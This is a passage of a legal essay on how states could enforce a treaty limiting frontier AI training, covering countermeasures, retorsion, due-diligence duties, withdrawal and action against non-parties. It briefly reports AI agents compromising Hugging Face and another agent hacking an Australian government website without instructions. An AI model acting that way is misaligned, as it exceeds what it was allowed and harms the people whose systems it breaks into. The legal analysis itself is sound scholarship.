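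If an AI treaty required every party to impose costly sanctions whenever a violation was found, governments would have a strong reason to prevent such findings. The duty could therefore make the treaty's institutions more reluctant to find violations. The United States and China would also be unlikely to accept a duty to sanction each other.

Narrower duties seem more promising. Parties could promise not to sell a violator the chips that another party has stopped selling it, which would cost them only the extra sales. They could also set up a common fund to compensate the states that lose most from an embargo. Scher and colleagues suggest fitting new AI chips with hardware locks, so that the chips need regular approval from several parties to keep working. Other states would then lose little by withholding approval from a violator. If the treaty made approval conditional on compliance, withholding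 it would not breach any obligation either.

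## If the AI developer were outside the treaty

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligation for an outside state unless that state accepts it in writing. Suppose a state stays out of the AI treaty and trains a model with 10^25 operations, ten times the draft's limit. It has breached nothing by doing so, and without a breach no state can take countermeasures, even one that a breach would have injured.

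A developer outside the treaty could still defeat its purpose. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the closest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly all other states, but a government determined to build superintelligence has the most reason to stay out.

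A government can also accept limits without joining the treaty. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is not a party to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the NPT's principles and lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. A public promise may be enough, since the ICJ held in *Nuclear Tests* (1974) that France had bound itself by announcing the end of its atmospheric tests. A state that has signed the AI treaty but not ratified it must not defeat the treaty's purpose, as a very large training run might well do, unless it has made clear that it will not join.

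### Refusing chips, services and visas

Other states can still respond by retorsion, which does not require a breach. When India and Pakistan, which had never joined the NPT, tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, the United States cut off most aid and military sales, and Japan froze new loans. Neither government had to show that the tests were unlawful. India and Pakistan kept their weapons, and by late 2001 the United States had lifted most of its sanctions.

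Retorsion would probably hurt an AI developer more, because advanced chips and the machines that make them come from only a few countries. Parties could refuse to sell the developer either, close their cloud data centres to its companies and deny visas to its engineers. Article VIII of the draft already forbids parties to fund, teach, host or otherwise assist prohibited research, with no exception for research in countries outside the agreement.

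The treaty does not release its parties from obligations they already owe the outsider. If both sides belong to the WTO, a chip embargo may have to be justified under GATT's security exception. In December 2022 China complained to the WTO about American controls on chip exports, and the United States replied that the organisation could not review matters of national security. WTO panels have not accepted such a broad claim. Still, the exception suits this situation better than countermeasures do, because it does not require a breach by the target. The outsider would probably answer that its training run is an ordinary commercial project and that the leading AI powers merely want to protect their lead.

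For cloud computing and other services, the restrictions depend on which sectors each WTO member has promised to open. Investment treaties can be stricter. They typically require fair treatment of foreign investors and compensation for expropriation, and many older ones have no security exception. In 2022 Huawei brought a claim against Sweden under the China-Sweden investment treaty for excluding it from the country's 5G networks. A party that closed a data centre owned by a company from an outside state could face a similar claim. Visa bans raise the fewest problems, although the United States, as host of the UN, has agreed to admit foreign diplomats on UN business.

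### Duties that bind every state

Countermeasures become possible again if the outsider has broken a rule that binds it even without an AI treaty. This is most likely to be the no-harm rule, under which a state may not let its territory be used to cause serious harm abroad. In *Trail Smelter* (1941), arbitrators held Canada responsible for damage that a private smelter's fumes caused to land in the United States. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the ICJ held Albania responsible when mines in its waters struck two British warships, because Albania must have known about the minefield and gave no warning. The rule requires due diligence, so a state must take all reasonable steps to prevent the harm but does not have to succeed.

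The ICJ explained this duty at length in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025, which the United Nations circulated to the General Assembly. The opinion concerns the environment, but several of its points would help someone who wanted to apply the duty to AI:

- The duty arises as soon as there is a risk of significant harm, even if no harm has occurred.
- The more probable and serious the harm, the more care a state must take.
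- A state must regulate private companies and enforce its rules. If it fails to do so, it is responsible for its own omission, even when the companies' conduct is not attributable to it.
- Scientific uncertainty does not justify delay, and a state that disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" has not been diligent.
- States with more money and expertise must do more.

The Court also said that a state outside the climate treaties bears the full burden of showing that its policies meet its customary duties, unless it cooperates with the parties in an equivalent way. A court could treat an AI treaty similarly, as evidence of what a careful government does. But nearly every state has joined the main climate treaty, and an AI treaty's limits would be much weaker evidence if only a few dozen governments had accepted them.

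Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that human rights law already obliges states to regulate AI. They start from the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm. They consider it a general principle of international law that now extends beyond the environment to any threat to human existence. The right to life requires governments to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. They argue that the two rules together oblige states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even though nobody knows how large that risk is.

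This argument has the advantage of not depending on environmental damage. However, it uses precaution more ambitiously than the ICJ did. The Court said only that precaution, "where applicable", guides states in deciding how much care to take.

Human rights treaties also mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction. In *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights refused to let young people in Portugal sue 32 other countries over their emissions. The argument from extinction partly avoids this problem, because a model that could kill everyone would also endanger the population of the country that trained it. The government would then be failing to protect its own people, and other states could object on the ground that all states have an interest in protecting basic human rights.

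### How far the climate analogy goes

The ICJ set a strict standard for climate policy because it considered the risk "indisputably established". It relied on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which governments help to approve. There is no comparable body of agreed evidence on AI risk. Druzin and colleagues concede that there is no scientific consensus on the probability of extinction. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of the researchers who answered saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks.

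Figures like these, along with AI companies' warnings, make it hard for a government to justify ignoring the risk. Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that those warnings demand urgent international efforts to regulate the technology. Their argument supports regulation but does not establish that a state outside a treaty is already breaking the law. But if a company's chief executive has publicly warned of catastrophe, the government that supervises the company can hardly say it had no notice.

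It could not easily claim that supervision was impossible either. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) maintains that frontier AI development can be constrained in ways that can be verified and independently audited. Under the climate opinion, states are expected to use readily available technology to reduce a risk, so workable audits would raise the standard of care.

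It is much less clear that due diligence requires a ban on large training runs. A government could license developers, test their models and still permit a run of 10^25 operations. Scher and colleagues chose a conservative limit because, as they admit, nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities. That is sensible in a treaty, but it would help a state outside it argue that exceeding the limit is not negligent in itself.

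AI has already caused some harm. Writing for EJIL: Talk!, Tsvetelina van Benthem (2026) lists several recent incidents in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty*. In July 2026, OpenAI agents compromised Hugging Face, a developer of computational tools, and in late September another agent reportedly hacked an Australian government website without instructions. Van Benthem asks whether a state can violate another's sovereignty through an AI system that it did not intend to cause harm.

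If intent is unnecessary, a state whose own AI system broke into a foreign ministry would have injured the foreign state, which could take ordinary countermeasures without an AI treaty. A private company's system is a harder case, because the victim state would normally have to prove that the company's home state had failed to exercise due diligence. These incidents are good evidence that governments need to control AI agents, but weak evidence that a particular training run threatens humanity.

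### When does the breach occur?

Countermeasures require an existing breach, but a government's failure to regulate may already be one, so other states may be able to respond to a future danger. The climate opinion supports this view, because it says that a state can be responsible without having caused damage and gives the failure to regulate emissions as an example of a wrongful act.

The ICJ took the opposite approach in an earlier judgment, *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007). It held that a state must act to prevent genocide as soon as it learns of a serious risk, but breaches this duty only if genocide actually takes place. Article 14 of the ILC Articles contains a similar rule for obligations to prevent a particular event. The Court did not have to reconcile the two approaches in its climate opinion, because it found that emissions were already causing significant harm. If the 2007 approach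 applied to AI, a state outside the treaty would breach its duty only when the catastrophe occurred, and countermeasures would then be useless.

Procedural duties offer a way around the problem, because the ICJ treats the duty to assess a risk as separate from the duty to prevent the harm. In 2015 it held that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road along a river on its border with Nicaragua without first assessing the environmental effects, even though Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused significant harm. By analogy, the easiest accusation to prove against a state outside the AI treaty might be that it allowed a dangerous training run without assessing the risks.

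But this accusation would justify little, because countermeasures must end once the target complies, and the outsider could comply by carrying out a serious assessment. If the outsider concluded in good faith that the training run was safe enough, other states would have to stop their countermeasures even though it continued.

### Who could respond to the breach?

Before any harm occurs, few states could show that the outsider's negligence specially affected them. The rest would have to argue that the duty is owed to all states. The ICJ reached that conclusion about climate duties because every state has an interest in commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas. A data centre is not a commons, so states would have to rely on a common interest in human survival. Nobody would dispute that interest in principle, but the outsider would deny that its model threatened human survival.

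Even if a court accepted this interest, the climate opinion does not establish that non-injured states may take countermeasures. The Court only repeated the claims that Article 48 already allows. Supporters of third-party countermeasures could cite its remark that climate breaches may give rise to "the entire panoply of legal consequences", but the Court was describing the responsible state's duties to stop the breach, avoid repeating it and repair the damage. The General Assembly had not asked how other states could enforce those duties, so the Court's silence on countermeasures is not a rejection of them either.

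A non-injured state that took countermeasures against an outsider would therefore have to show both that the outsider had already broken general international law and that non-injured states may respond. Both points are uncertain. If the state had an even chance on each, and the two were independent, it would have a one-in-four chance of succeeding on both. Against a party to the treaty, the breach would be clear, so only the second point would be uncertain.

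### Leaving the treaty

A party might also withdraw before it starts training. The version of the draft on the If Anyone Builds It website allows this on much the same grounds as the NPT, but with twelve months' notice instead of three. During that year, the state must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable.

This requirement addresses a weakness in the NPT that North Korea exposed. A state can acquire nuclear technology as a member and keep it when it leaves. In early 1993 the IAEA suspected that North Korea had concealed plutonium and asked to inspect two sites. North Korea announced its withdrawal in March but suspended it in June, one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, because only one day of the original notice period remained.

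Other governments disputed that a state could suspend its notice period and later resume it. Even a new notice would have expired by April 2003, so the objection affects later events only if the defective notice never took effect. The NPT's members have not settled whether the withdrawal was valid. At a meeting in 2003, the chair avoided a ruling by keeping North Korea's nameplate in his custody. If the withdrawal was valid, North Korea did not breach the NPT when it tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

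Under the Vienna Convention, a state that withdraws from a treaty no longer has to perform it, but existing legal claims remain. In 2009 the Security Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations of the NPT it committed before withdrawing.

After a state withdraws, however, countermeasures against it have a narrower purpose. As the climate opinion notes, the duty to end a breach lasts only while the obligation is in force. Other states can therefore no longer use countermeasures to make that state observe the training limit. They can still demand reparation for breaches it committed while a party, which means restoring, as far as possible, the situation that would have existed without those breaches.

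This distinction gives the draft's surrender clause some force even after a state leaves the treaty. If a state left without giving up its chips, reparation would arguably include surrendering its large clusters, because it would have had none if it had kept its promise. Injured states could continue their countermeasures until it surrendered them. A state that surrendered everything, left and later built new clusters would be in the same position as one that had never joined. But few governments that wanted superintelligence would accept the delay of rebuilding, so a would-be developer is more likely to leave in breach.

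The Security Council can also bind an outsider, as it did with North Korea. On 11 October 2006 Japan announced a ban on North Korean imports and ships. North Korea was not a WTO member, so this was probably retorsion. Three days later the Council ordered North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons and demanded that it retract its withdrawal from the NPT. The order bound North Korea as a UN member, whatever its status under the NPT. The Council could issue a similar order to an AI developer if it found a threat to the peace. The United States and China would presumably support an order to protect their own agreement, but Britain, France or Russia could veto it.

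### The draft's claim to act against outsiders

Article XII of the draft allows Protective Actions against any state, "whether a Party or a non-Party". But it requires activities "in violation of" the draft's articles, which a state that never joined cannot violate. The drafters presumably meant activities that would be violations if a party carried them out. Clearer wording would not solve the legal problem, because parties cannot give each other rights over a state that has not agreed.

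A state outside the treaty can also refuse inspections without breaching any obligation, and it is not bound by the promise not to retaliate against Protective Actions. That promise would matter mainly for the state's allies, if they had joined.

Former parties differ from states that never joined because they once consented. The website version provides that a state remains subject to Protective Actions after it withdraws, and treaties can continue some obligations after withdrawal. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing investments for twenty years after a state leaves, and Italy continued to face claims after its withdrawal took effect in 2016. Consent to an asset freeze or to the remote shutdown of a cluster could perhaps survive withdrawal too. The validity of consent to bombing is doubtful even while a state is a party, and more so once it has left.

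| Measure | State that never joined | Former party that kept its chips in breach |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse chips, services or visas | Lawful, within the limits of trade and investment treaties | The same |
| Suspend an air services treaty without notice | Unlawful unless the state has broken general law | Possible countermeasure to obtain the chips |
| Freeze central bank reserves | Lawful only if immunity does not bind governments and no other obligation forbids it, or as a countermeasure | The same, but a countermeasure is easier to defend |
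| Disable a cluster remotely | No clear basis if it violates sovereignty | Possible if consent survives, or as a reversible countermeasure |
| Seize chips at sea | Normally needs the consent of the ship's flag state | The same, unless the former party is the flag state and its consent survives |
| Bomb a data centre | Needs a separate claim under the law on force | The same |

The countermeasures in the table are available to injured states, and to others only if third-party countermeasures are lawful.

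The draft mentions seizing chips at sea as one of its Protective Actions, and states have faced the same problem with missiles. In December 2002 a Spanish warship stopped the *So San*, which was carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen. The United States let the delivery go ahead because it found no rule prohibiting Yemen from accepting the missiles. It later made agreements with Liberia and Panama that allow searches of their ships for weapons of mass destruction and related goods. Many of the world's merchant ships are registered in those two countries. Parties to an AI treaty could make similar agreements for chips. They could then intercept some of an outsider's supplies with the flag state's consent, although they would still need a legal basis for keeping the cargo.
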